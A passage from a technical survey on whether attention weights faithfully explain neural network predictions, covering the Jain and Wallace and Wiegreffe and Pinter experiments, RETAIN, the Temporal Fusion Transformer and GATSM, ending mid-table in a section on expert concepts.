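where ŷ stands for a network's prediction and α for its attention weights. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, which has no upper limit. A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights and less on copying the predictions. The correct labels don't appear in the formula. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works across the whole dataset.

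The table shows some of the results on test texts. The second row for each dataset shows the network that Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight. It had the best F1 among the networks whose attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

| Dataset | λ | JSD | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
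| | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.643 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.936 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 |
| | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
| | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.872 |
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| | 0.01 | 0.691 | 0.039 | 0.885 |
| SST | 0 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.816 |
| | 0.000525 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 |
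| | 0.001 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 0.815 |
| | 0.01 | 0.624 | 0.036 | 0.821 |

On IMDB, raising λ from 0 to 0.0008 increases the average JSD from 0.043 to 0.405, while the TVD rises only from 0.011 to 0.014 and F1 stays at 0.906. A properly trained network can therefore have very different heatmaps from the original and still make nearly the same predictions. This is much of what Jain and Wallace claimed, but their evidence depended on swapping weights by hand.

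Wiegreffe and Pinter plot these results as a curve for each dataset, with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical. A convex curve stays low before it climbs, which means the weights can change a lot before the predictions do. If the curve is concave, it climbs steeply at first, so even a modest change in the weights changes the predictions a lot. Most of the curves are convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate.

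Wiegreffe and Pinter also call the size of the earlier paper's effect "a considerable exaggeration", because Jain and Wallace's results lie well below the trained adversary's curves. The earlier paper's text-by-text search often came close to the maximum JSD of about 0.69 while keeping the TVD within 0.01. The trained adversary reached a similar JSD on IMDB only with a TVD of 0.039. On Diabetes, the TVD rose to 0.069 and the adversary's F1 dropped to 0.643.

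The original network and both kinds of adversary give a film-review line praising "brilliant and moving performances" a probability above 0.998 of being positive. The text-by-text search moved all the attention onto a single arbitrary word. The trained adversary couldn't move as far from the original weights and left several words with weights above 0.1.

But part of the gap between the two methods is unrelated to attention. With λ at 0, training does not push the adversary's attention weights away from the original model's, yet its TVD is still 0.011 on IMDB and 0.032 on SST, because a newly trained network does not copy the original exactly. Jain and Wallace's search leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it starts from a TVD of zero. The search did exaggerate how freely the weights can change, but by somewhat less than the gap between their results and the curves suggests.

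SST is an outlier because the JSD increases from 0.075 to 0.624 as λ rises from 0 to 0.01, while the TVD barely moves. This fits the earlier finding that uniform attention does almost as well on SST. Yet SST is also the dataset whose heatmaps hardly changed between random seeds. A stable heatmap therefore doesn't show that the predictions depend on that attention pattern, because training may favour the same words every time even though the network could make the same predictions while attending to others.

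The summaries that the network classifies as positive for diabetes are at the other extreme. Their curve is nearly concave, so even small changes to the weights change the predictions. Jain and Wallace had found the same exception with their own search. Because two such different methods agree, this is probably the best-supported use of a heatmap in either paper.

It is less clear what we can infer about the original network from the adversary's different heatmaps, because training changes the adversary's hidden states as well as its attention weights. The adversary could learn to store information about "brilliant" in the hidden state at "by" and put its attention weight there. The heatmap would then correctly show which hidden state the adversary uses, but readers could wrongly conclude that it relies on the word "by" rather than "brilliant".

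In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to remove the freedom that makes alternative weights possible by stripping out the part of the weights that has no effect on the attention layer's output. They call what remains "efficient attention". In the previous section's example, where three positions contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the score, both sets of weights reduce to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which credits the two contributing positions equally. Naim and Asher report that original and adversarial weights with the same predictions share one efficient version. This is true by construction when both sets apply to the same hidden states and give the same output.

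They also offer a proof that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them easy to read as a heatmap, but the proof is wrong. The method gives a single answer, but a heatmap can't always show it. For example, if the contributions are 0, 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

### Using the weights to guide a simpler network

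The remaining test measures whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a word-by-word network, similar to Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, that averages the words' vectors using weights supplied from outside the network for each text, in both training and testing. The LSTM's weights should help this simpler network if they pick out informative words, and adversarial weights should help just as much if they are equally good alternatives.

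The table gives F1 scores, with the original LSTM's score in the last row for comparison. The adversarial weights come from the networks trained with λ set to 0.001.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
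| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *Original LSTM's own F1* | *0.775* | *0.938* | *0.831* | *0.902* |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network scored higher with the LSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it came close to the full LSTM or matched it. On Diabetes it also beat the LSTM with uniform attention, which scored 0.706, so good weights helped more there than a recurrent encoder. These results are evidence against the idea that learned attention weights are arbitrary.

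The adversarial weights do much worse on three of the datasets. The clearest case is IMDB, where the adversarial LSTM scores 0.905, as good as the original, but its weights bring the simple network down to 0.700, far below what uniform weights achieve. On SST they bring it down to 0.592, below the 0.667 from labeling every sentence positive. The Diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary was itself a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 of 0.690.

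On Anemia, unlike the other datasets, the adversarial weights guide the network as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that positive summaries, which are the majority, contain a few telling words that an adversary can't easily avoid. The Anemia adversary also stayed closer to the original, with an average JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference seems too small to explain much of the result, which remains somewhat puzzling.

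The guide test is scored against correct labels, so it doesn't quite measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that faithfulness tests not use correct labels supplied by people, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The guide test shows that the LSTM's weights highlight words that are informative about the task, but not quite that the LSTM based its predictions on those words. Training the simple network to reproduce the LSTM's predictions, including its mistakes, would come closer to measuring faithfulness.

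Another complication is that the LSTM reads the whole text before it computes the weights. If it classes a mixed review as positive and therefore puts its weight on the praise, the weights carry that classification to the simple network. The adversary's poor results can also be read another way, because its weights apply to hidden states that the simple network doesn't have. The weights may be a bad guide to words and still accurately describe how the adversary works.

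Wiegreffe and Pinter summarize three conditions that attention must meet to count as a faithful explanation: the task must need it, it must be hard to manipulate, and it must work out of context. None of the tests for these conditions requires text input, and a later section describes their use on video.

### Which uses need a faithful explanation?

The objection that one explanation doesn't rule out another depends on what we want from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, several can be good at once, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace's case then fails. Testing whether heatmaps are plausible would take experiments with people, which neither team ran. But if the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives are a problem. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention analysis hasn't captured how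 the model works. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness, so the objection has much less force against them.

Some uses require faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and recommends whether to grant bail. People need to know if it relies on the words "white" or "black", which a convincing but unfaithful explanation could hide. Wiegreffe and Pinter also imagine a system that forecasts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation about cloud formations would be more plausible, but an engineer repairing the system needs the explanation that describes what it learned.

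Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. The training also penalized attention to those words. The networks kept using these words, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted them, and people who looked at the heatmaps believed the models were unbiased.

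For other purposes, plausibility or usefulness is enough. Jain and Wiegreffe say that Jain was originally interested in attention as a way to help curators find the relevant parts of medical documents. If a curator reads the highlighted passage and judges it herself, it matters little if the network relied on something else. Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which people finished a task faster with heatmaps from attention trained to match human judgement than with ordinary or random heatmaps. A doctor can use a plausible heatmap to find a sentence in a long discharge summary, but needs a faithful one to decide whether the predicted diagnosis rests on sound evidence.

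However, an explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, describing agreement with people as the more principled standard for high-stakes uses. It trains a network to turn attention patterns into explanations that match words chosen by people. Part of its reasoning is sound, because deleting words to test faithfulness creates unnatural texts, and a network may compensate for a missing word by using others. But agreement with people can't reveal a model that is right for the wrong reasons, which is a serious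 failure in high-stakes uses. The bail system, for example, could score perfectly on this standard while relying on race.

Bastings and Filippova think the choice of method follows once researchers say who an explanation is for. They observe that explanations in papers on attention are usually meant for model developers, who want to know which inputs mattered most. They see no good reason to use attention for that purpose, since gradient-based and similar methods trace the whole path from input to output and take little extra computation. They concede that those methods also have faults, and that attention may suit other users and goals. Bibal and colleagues answer that networks already learn attention to improve their performance, so it would be convenient if attention could also explain the networks.

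Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies the model and must leave out some of its detail. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The Diabetes results fit this approach, since the weights are hard to change when the network predicts diabetes and much easier to change when it doesn't. Bibal and colleagues list how to quantify faithfulness among the open questions.

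### What the paper concludes

*Attention is not not Explanation* argues that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't think that their paper or Jain and Wallace's invalidates earlier work that used attention to give plausible reasons. They confirm that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and say that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of how a model links input to output. They also find that trained attention learns something meaningful about which words matter, which an adversary can't easily reproduce. They argue that Jain and Wallace's experiments don't disprove the usefulness of attention for explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention does explain predictions. In their 2020 summary they caution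 against any "one-size-fits-all stance" and advise researchers to test each model and task separately.

Later papers often cite only half of this. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper as a rebuttal, then treats its own model's attention weights as useful explanations. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) refers to a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of a model's inner workings. No such consensus exists, and Jacovi and Goldberg list Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper among those that cast doubt on whether attention is faithful. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the paper with resolving why high attention can have little effect, by separating plausible from faithful explanations. That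 distinction clarifies the question but doesn't establish whether a given heatmap is faithful. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to the paper's meaning when it describes attention as a useful but imperfect signal under certain conditions.

By 2023 the two sides' views had become similar. Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model, and that both of their searches for adversarial weights succeeded to varying degrees. They are more pessimistic about transformers. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens. On the harder tasks that now interest researchers, they consider attention no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions. They still think it is worth studying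 to learn how transformers work in general.

The two groups also wrote a paper together, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). As Jain and Wiegreffe describe it, the method first selects the words whose attention weights are above a threshold, then classifies the text using only those words. The other words can't affect the classifier directly. However, the selection step still reads the whole text, and the method doesn't explain why it selects those words.

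## The case for attention in temporal models designed to be interpretable

The networks in the 2019 dispute were ordinary text classifiers with an attention layer on top. Some designers of temporal models instead arrange the whole network so that people can read its attention weights. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) did this for health records. *TSEM* (2022) describes RETAIN as the first in a line of attention models for time series with several variables.

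Choi and colleagues wanted the accuracy of a recurrent network, but also the visible effect of each risk factor that doctors value in simpler models such as logistic regression. They thought adding attention on top of a recurrent encoder didn't achieve this, because the recurrence in the hidden states "hinders interpretation of the model". Jain and Wallace later suspected a similar cause when their BiLSTM's attention weights disagreed with gradients.

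Choi and colleagues' main task was to predict heart failure from the previous 18 months of a patient's visits. The data covered 3,884 patients who were diagnosed with heart failure and 28,903 who were not. Each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, which they sorted into 615 groups. An average visit has about three codes, so a reader who knows that a visit mattered still doesn't know which code was responsible.

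### How RETAIN makes a prediction

Attention models usually have a recurrent encoder and a simple attention layer. RETAIN instead uses a simple linear layer to turn each visit into a vector, and uses recurrent networks only to compute the attention weights.

Let xⱼ be a list of 615 zeros and ones showing which codes visit j contains. The linear embedding is

vⱼ = W xⱼ

where W is a learned matrix with one column for each code. The vector vⱼ is therefore the sum of the columns for the codes at that visit, and nothing from any other visit enters it.

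Two recurrent networks then process these vectors from the latest visit to the earliest. The first produces a score for each visit, and a softmax turns the scores into visit weights αⱼ. The second produces a vector βⱼ for each visit, with one number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of vⱼ. Choi and colleagues call these numbers variable-level attention weights, which is a little misleading because they apply to coordinates of the embedding rather than to individual codes. Unlike the visit weights, they can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

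RETAIN combines the two kinds of weight to get a single vector, and a final layer turns it into a probability:

c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

ŷ = σ(u · c + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and u and b are learned.

Choi and colleagues chose the backward order partly to imitate a doctor, who starts with a patient's recent history. They also wanted to avoid giving the first visit the same score and β at every later prediction, which would happen if the networks ran forward, because they would have processed only that visit by that point. The backward order may not matter much in general. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, saw no benefit from it when they adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose.

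The linear embedding doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. RETAIN's area under the ROC curve was 0.871, the same as for an ordinary two-layer recurrent network and well above the 0.790 of logistic regression. A network with a recurrent embedding and visit weights alone scored 0.872, a difference well within the margin of error.

### From weights to contributions

Because the embedding and the final layer are both linear, the score before the final squashing function splits into one term for each code at each visit. The score is

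s = u · Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b

Writing vⱼ as a sum of columns, vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖ Wₖ, and moving the sum outside gives

s = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ u · (βⱼ ⊙ Wₖ) xⱼₖ + b

The contribution of code k at visit j is its term in this sum:

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ u · (βⱼ ⊙ Wₖ) xⱼₖ

The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score. A contribution can be negative, so it can show that a code lowers the predicted risk, which an attention weight can't do.

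Suppose a patient has an older visit for a skin disorder and a recent one with two codes, heart valve disease and an anticoagulant. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding have two coordinates, with u = (1, 1) and b = −2. The numbers are invented.

| Code | α | β | Column of W | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder (older visit) | 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.06 |
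| Heart valve disease (recent visit) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 0.4 × (2.4 + 0.5) = 1.16 |
| Anticoagulant (recent visit) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.5) | (−1, 0.6) | 0.4 × (−0.8 + 0.3) = −0.20 |

The contributions sum to 1.02, so the score is −0.98 and the predicted risk is about 0.27. A heatmap of the visit weights would highlight the older visit, even though that visit adds only 0.06 to the score and the recent one adds 0.96.

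Choi and colleagues therefore base their interpretation on the contributions. They write that the visit weight alone shows which visit is influential "but not why". Even this seems to overstate what the visit weight shows, since in the example the less influential visit has the larger weight.

The RETAIN paper illustrates the method with one patient, who had skin problems before developing an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The early skin codes contributed little to the prediction of heart failure and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. This is what a doctor would expect, so the explanation is plausible. A single case can't show much more than plausibility. A later section compares RETAIN's scores with known answers.

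RETAIN's design also avoids the objection that a hidden state mixes information from many positions. Each vector describes only its own position, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, so a reader can trace a contribution to an entry in the record.

### What the formula holds fixed

The contribution formula holds α and β constant, or in Choi and colleagues' words, "fixed as the attention of doctors". But the recurrent networks compute both from the patient's codes, so a code can also affect the prediction by changing the attention weights.

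In the example, the anticoagulant contributes −0.20, so according to the formula, deleting it should raise the predicted risk from 0.27 to 0.31. But the deletion also changes the input to the recurrent networks. Suppose the visit weights shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 as a result, while β stays the same. Valve disease then contributes 0.87 and the skin disorder 0.07, and the predicted risk falls to 0.26, even though the anticoagulant's contribution was negative.

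Choi and colleagues' patient is an example of this second route. When they added two heart medications to the record, the predicted risk fell from 0.247 to 0.217. The medications had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Those two diagnoses were still in the record, and their columns of W don't change after training, so their contributions can only have shrunk because α or β changed. The formula shows this as a smaller effect of the diseases, although adding the drugs caused it.

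Reversing the order of the patient's visits lowered RETAIN's predicted risk from about 25% to 9%. The embeddings ignore order, so the whole difference came through the attention weights. Everything RETAIN has learned about timing, and about how one code changes the meaning of another, is in the two recurrent networks that produce α and β. The contributions describe the last step of the calculation exactly but don't explain how those networks produce the weights. Jain and Wallace accepted the same limitation when they held attention weights fixed to compute gradients. Applied to RETAIN's score, their gradient would be the contribution formula without the final xⱼₖ.

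The limitation affects what we can conclude from small contributions. De Bois and colleagues forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead for 12 people with diabetes, using three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses. They took the absolute value of each contribution, because contributions can be positive in one forecast and negative in another, and divided it by the total to get shares they could average over many forecasts. They report that the model doesn't use values more than an hour old.

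The contributions don't support a conclusion that strong. De Bois and colleagues ran the recurrent networks forward in time, so a reading from two hours ago can still influence the weights on the latest readings. They also rescaled each input to have a mean of zero, so a reading exactly at the mean contributes zero whatever its weight, even if knowing that the reading was normal is informative.

Still, RETAIN gave them much more detail than a standard attention model would have, and it was only modestly less accurate than the best deep network they tested. Its typical error was 19.5 mg/dL for the people with type 2 diabetes and 20.3 for those with type 1, compared with 18.5 and 19.3 for the deep network. A single decision tree had errors of about 24 in both groups.

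### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

RETAIN explains one prediction at a time. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Lim, Arık and colleagues wanted to show what a model had learned across a whole dataset. Their model forecasts many steps ahead, for example predicting a product's sales in one shop over the next 30 days. Its inputs are fixed facts, such as the shop's location; values known in advance, such as holidays; and values known only for the past, such as sales.

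"Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting" argues that the usual methods for explaining a finished model, such as LIME and SHAP, are poorly suited to time series because they ignore the order of the inputs. It also argues that ordinary attention over time steps can't show which variables matter. Its model therefore has one set of weights for variables and another for time steps.

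The variable selection weights come first. The model turns each variable at time t into a vector and processes it in a small network of its own, giving ξₜ⁽ʲ⁾ for variable j. Another small network takes all the variables at that time step, together with a summary of the fixed facts, and produces a score for each variable. A softmax turns the scores into weights vₜ⁽ʲ⁾, and the model adds up the weighted vectors:

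ξₜ = Σⱼ vₜ⁽ʲ⁾ ξₜ⁽ʲ⁾

Lim and colleagues collect these weights over the whole test set and report their medians. For grocery sales, past sales had the largest weight of the 11 past inputs, at 0.32. Of the inputs known in advance, national holidays had a weight of 0.22 and promotions 0.17. For electricity use, the hour of the day had a weight of 0.46 and past consumption 0.36.

As with any softmax, these weights are relative. The customer's identity had a weight of exactly 1.000 in the electricity model because it was the only fixed input. The weights also have no sign, so a weight of 0.22 on holidays doesn't show whether a holiday raises or lowers the sales forecast. Choi and colleagues converted their weights into contributions, but Lim and colleagues don't.

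### Making several heads readable

The model's attention over time steps has up to four heads. In an ordinary transformer, each head multiplies its weights by its own value vectors, which makes the average of the heads' weights hard to interpret. Suppose two heads put a weight of 0.9 on the same hour yesterday, but the value for that hour is 2 in one head and −2 in the other. If the model adds their outputs, the two contributions cancel, even though the average weight is 0.9.

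Lim and colleagues solve this by making all the heads share the same values. If Aₕ is the table of weights from head h, V holds the shared values and there are H heads, the output before a final linear layer is

(1/H) Σₕ (Aₕ V) = ((1/H) Σₕ Aₕ) V

The averaged table on the right contains the exact weights the model applies to the values, so it's legitimate to plot. The model also has only one attention layer, so there are no weights from different layers to combine. These choices remove two of the difficulties that transformers add compared with the single-layer networks of 2019.

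The model was accurate as well as interpretable. Across four datasets, its errors were on average 7% lower than the next best model's for median forecasts and 9% lower for 90th-percentile forecasts.

### What the designers read from the plots

For each dataset, Lim and colleagues plot the attention weights on past time steps, averaged over the test set. The electricity and road traffic models each receive the past 168 hours, and their weights have clear spikes at daily intervals. The grocery model has a weaker weekly pattern, with most of the weight on the last few days. The stock market volatility model spreads its average weights almost evenly over the past year, and Lim and colleagues compare this to a moving average that smooths out noise.

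They also used the weights to detect unusual periods. For the S&P 500 share index, they measured how far each day's attention weights were from their long-run average. The distance peaked when volatility was high, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The weights were spread about evenly in calm periods and shifted towards sharp changes in trend in turbulent ones.

Plotting averages and percentiles of attention weights over a whole test set partly answers Jain and Wallace's complaint that researchers show heatmaps for only a few examples. A daily pattern that appears across 370 electricity customers is unlikely to be an accident of one forecast.

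*Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Arik and Pfister, 2021) announced the journal version of the work and reported that retail and logistics companies had used the model to forecast demand. Arik and Pfister write that the attention weights reveal which past time steps are most important to the model's decisions. They expect the plots to build trust because "the output confirms expected known patterns".

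The argument about trust concerns whether the attention pattern looks plausible. Checking this can catch mistakes, since an electricity model whose attention shows no daily pattern would deserve a closer look. But almost any competent model of electricity demand should show one, so finding it doesn't establish that the forecast depends on the hours with high attention weights.

### Attention on top of a recurrent layer

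Whether the plots support Arik and Pfister's stronger statement depends on what the attention weights apply to. Unlike RETAIN, the Temporal Fusion Transformer has recurrence in its hidden states. After variable selection, an LSTM processes the sequence, and the attention layer operates on the result. Lim and colleagues included the LSTM because a value in a time series often matters only in relation to its neighbours, as with a sudden jump.

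The vector at 15:00 yesterday can therefore contain information from any earlier hour in the window. A skip connection also adds that hour's inputs, and a learned gate controls how much of the LSTM's output is added to them. The attention weight on this vector applies mostly to the inputs at 15:00 if the gate is nearly closed, but to a summary of the hours up to 15:00 if it is open. The attention plot looks the same in both cases. A later section covers how much this mixing matters.

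Another skip connection carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer, straight to the final forecasting layer. An hour with almost no attention weight can still influence the forecast through this connection, because the LSTM carries information from the past into the steps being forecast.

Lim and colleagues tested how much each part of their model matters by removing it and retraining. They replaced the attention weights with a learned table that was the same for every input, and in a separate test they replaced the LSTM with simple markers of position. These two changes reduced accuracy the most, raising the error for the 90th percentile by more than 6% on average and by more than 20% on some datasets. Attention that adapts to the input therefore improves this model's forecasts.

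The electricity data were an exception, because removing the LSTM reduced the error of the median forecasts. Lim and colleagues suggest that strong daily cycles make the LSTM's local processing unnecessary there, and they recommend treating it as optional. Removing it would also make the attention plot easier to interpret, because each weight would then apply to a vector built only from that hour's inputs and the fixed facts about the customer.

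### How researchers present temporal attention now

Recent papers often use the language of these models without the features that justified it. *L-GTA* (2025), which generates artificial time series, describes temporal attention as giving each hidden state an importance weight that determines which past time steps are most relevant. This treats the weight on a hidden state as the importance of a time step, which is valid only if each hidden state mainly contains information about its own time step, as RETAIN's embeddings do by design.

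*TSRM* (Leppich, Stenger and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting model with several stacked attention layers. Convolutions summarise the input at different scales before each attention layer, so the weights don't line up with the original time steps. Leppich and colleagues map the weights back onto those steps by averaging, then highlight the parts of the series where the result exceeds a threshold. In an example with hourly data from an electricity transformer, the first layer's highlights fall mainly on peaks and troughs, while those from later layers fall on a repeated pattern and the last known value.

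In the main text, they say that this helps engineers understand the model and find essential patterns in the input. In an appendix, they more carefully call the example an interpretation of a snapshot that "cannot be taken as evidence of true explainability". This caution is justified because the second and third layers operate on the output of earlier layers, but the figure draws their weights on the raw series.

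Other researchers combine attention with a separate measure of importance. In *CNN-TFT explained by SHAP with multi-head attention weights for time series forecasting*, Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2025) forecast daily water flow at the Tucuruí hydroelectric plant in Brazil. They replace the Temporal Fusion Transformer's LSTM with convolutions and explain the forecasts with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline among the inputs, so each past day gets a positive or negative share.

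Stefenon and colleagues multiply each day's Shapley value by its average attention weight and smooth the result. They argue that attention shows where the model focuses and Shapley values show how much each day contributed, so the product should be more reliable than either alone. In their example, the latest ten days account for about 85% of the total size of the Shapley values, and the smoothed product is largest over the last six.

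It's hard to see what multiplying Shapley values by attention weights adds. Shapley values come from changing the inputs and running the whole model, so they already include any effect that passes through the attention layer. If two days have Shapley values of 6 and 2 and attention weights of 0.1 and 0.4, the products are 0.6 and 0.8. The second day then appears more important, although the first accounted for three times as much of the forecast. The products also don't add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, as the Shapley values do.

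The Shapley values and attention weights also refer to slightly different things. A Shapley value is for one day's flow, while an attention weight applies to the output of three convolutional layers, each spanning four positions, which can cover ten days. The model also passes the convolutions' output directly to the final layers, alongside the attention layer's output. A day that influences the forecast this way could have a large Shapley value and a small attention weight, and multiplying the two would then hide a real influence.

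### A transparent alternative

In *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) take RETAIN's approach further. They argue that explanation methods applied after training can be unfaithful to the model, so high-stakes uses need models that are transparent from the start. Their model, GATSM, extends the generalized additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results.

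GATSM passes each measurement through a curve fₘ for its variable, which is the same at every time step. An attention layer then weights the time steps. With a single attention head, the prediction at time t is

ŷₜ = Σᵤ Σₘ aₜᵤ fₘ(xᵤₘ) wₘ

where aₜᵤ is the weight on time step u, xᵤₘ is the value of variable m at that step and wₘ is a learned number. Each term belongs to one variable at one time. This is close to RETAIN's contribution formula, but a curve can represent effects that RETAIN's linear embedding can't, such as a temperature that is harmful when it's either too high or too low.

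The attention weights still depend on the other inputs, so Kim and colleagues write each term as a function of the whole series up to time t. But these weights are easier to trace than RETAIN's. The score for step u depends only on the measurements and positions of steps t and u, whereas a recurrent network can use many visits to produce one score.

With several heads, each head has its own output weights, and the exact contribution of a measurement is the sum of its terms over the heads. Kim and colleagues also plot the importance of each time step by adding up the heads' attention weights alone. Plotting the contributions is safer, because two heads can weight the same step heavily and push the prediction in opposite directions. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by sharing values across the heads.

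Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with 15 other models on eight datasets, and GATSM had the best average rank. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better. The last column gives the scores for GATSM without its attention layer or position markers.

| Dataset and measure | GATSM | Transformer | GATSM without temporal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, R² | 0.493 | 0.263 | 0.452 |
| Air quality, R² | 0.583 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
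| Heartbeat, area under ROC curve | 0.843 | 0.690 | 0.661 |
| Hospital mortality, area under ROC curve | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.854 |
| Sepsis, area under ROC curve | 0.797 | 0.789 | 0.798 |

Transparency lowers performance on some tasks. The transformer performs clearly better on air quality, probably because the variables interact in ways that separate curves can't capture. On the two hospital datasets, attention makes no difference to GATSM's accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a patient's current condition already reflects the earlier ones. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's first condition, a plot of attention over time would explain little about these predictions, however transparent the model is.

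A faithful explanation can also reveal problems in a model. The GATSM air quality model predicts the concentration of fine particles, and its curves for sulphur dioxide and ozone turn downward at high values, although high levels of both usually go with dirty air. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model had too few examples in that range, or that other variables interfere. The curves are implausible, but they describe how the model treats those gases, so someone who knows about air pollution could spot the problem before relying on the forecasts.

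## The case that attention over time steps need not match experts' concepts

An expert on air pollution can find fault with GATSM's curves because each curve belongs to a named gas. Most attention models for time series instead put their weights on learned vectors at numbered time steps. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this mismatch with experts' concepts is a main obstacle to using deep time series models more widely and safely. They write that a clinician may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to the onset of tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat.

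A concept here is a variable that is meaningful to the person using the model, such as the onset of tachycardia. Training pushes a forecaster towards accurate forecasts without pushing any vector inside the network to correspond to tachycardia. An attention weight can therefore be perfectly faithful and still fall on a vector that represents something the clinician has no name for.

Time steps can also be too short or too long to match an expert's concept. Suppose tachycardia sets in over ten minutes, and a model with one token per minute gives each of those minutes a weight of 0.04. The onset receives 0.4 of the total weight, but a single minute elsewhere with a weight of 0.08 looks twice as dark on the heatmap as any minute of the onset.

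This objection is separate from the 2019 dispute over faithfulness, though De Felice and colleagues use both. They say that attention weights do not, in general, provide reliable explanations, and cite Wiegreffe and Pinter alongside Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion was more qualified, as they held that attention can sometimes explain a prediction. The words "in general" make the citation defensible, but a reader could think that both sides had found attention unreliable.

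Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it sensible to treat attention as a form of partial transparency, because it gives an easily understood weighting of hidden states. De Felice and colleagues' argument about concepts is compatible with this, because it is directed at the hidden states and not at the weighting.

### One heatmap for two very different machines

The running example in *Position* is an engineer who monitors a machine with a model that predicts failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks about overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (cumulative exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear that stress causes). De Felice and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose the threshold is 80 degrees and thermal stress is the summed excess over it:

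sₜ = Σᵢ≤ₜ max(xᵢ − 80, 0)

where xᵢ is the reading at step i. The table shows three machines with four readings each, and the weights that an attention layer might give them.

| Readings | Steps with overheating | Thermal stress | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81, 81, 81, 81 | All four | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
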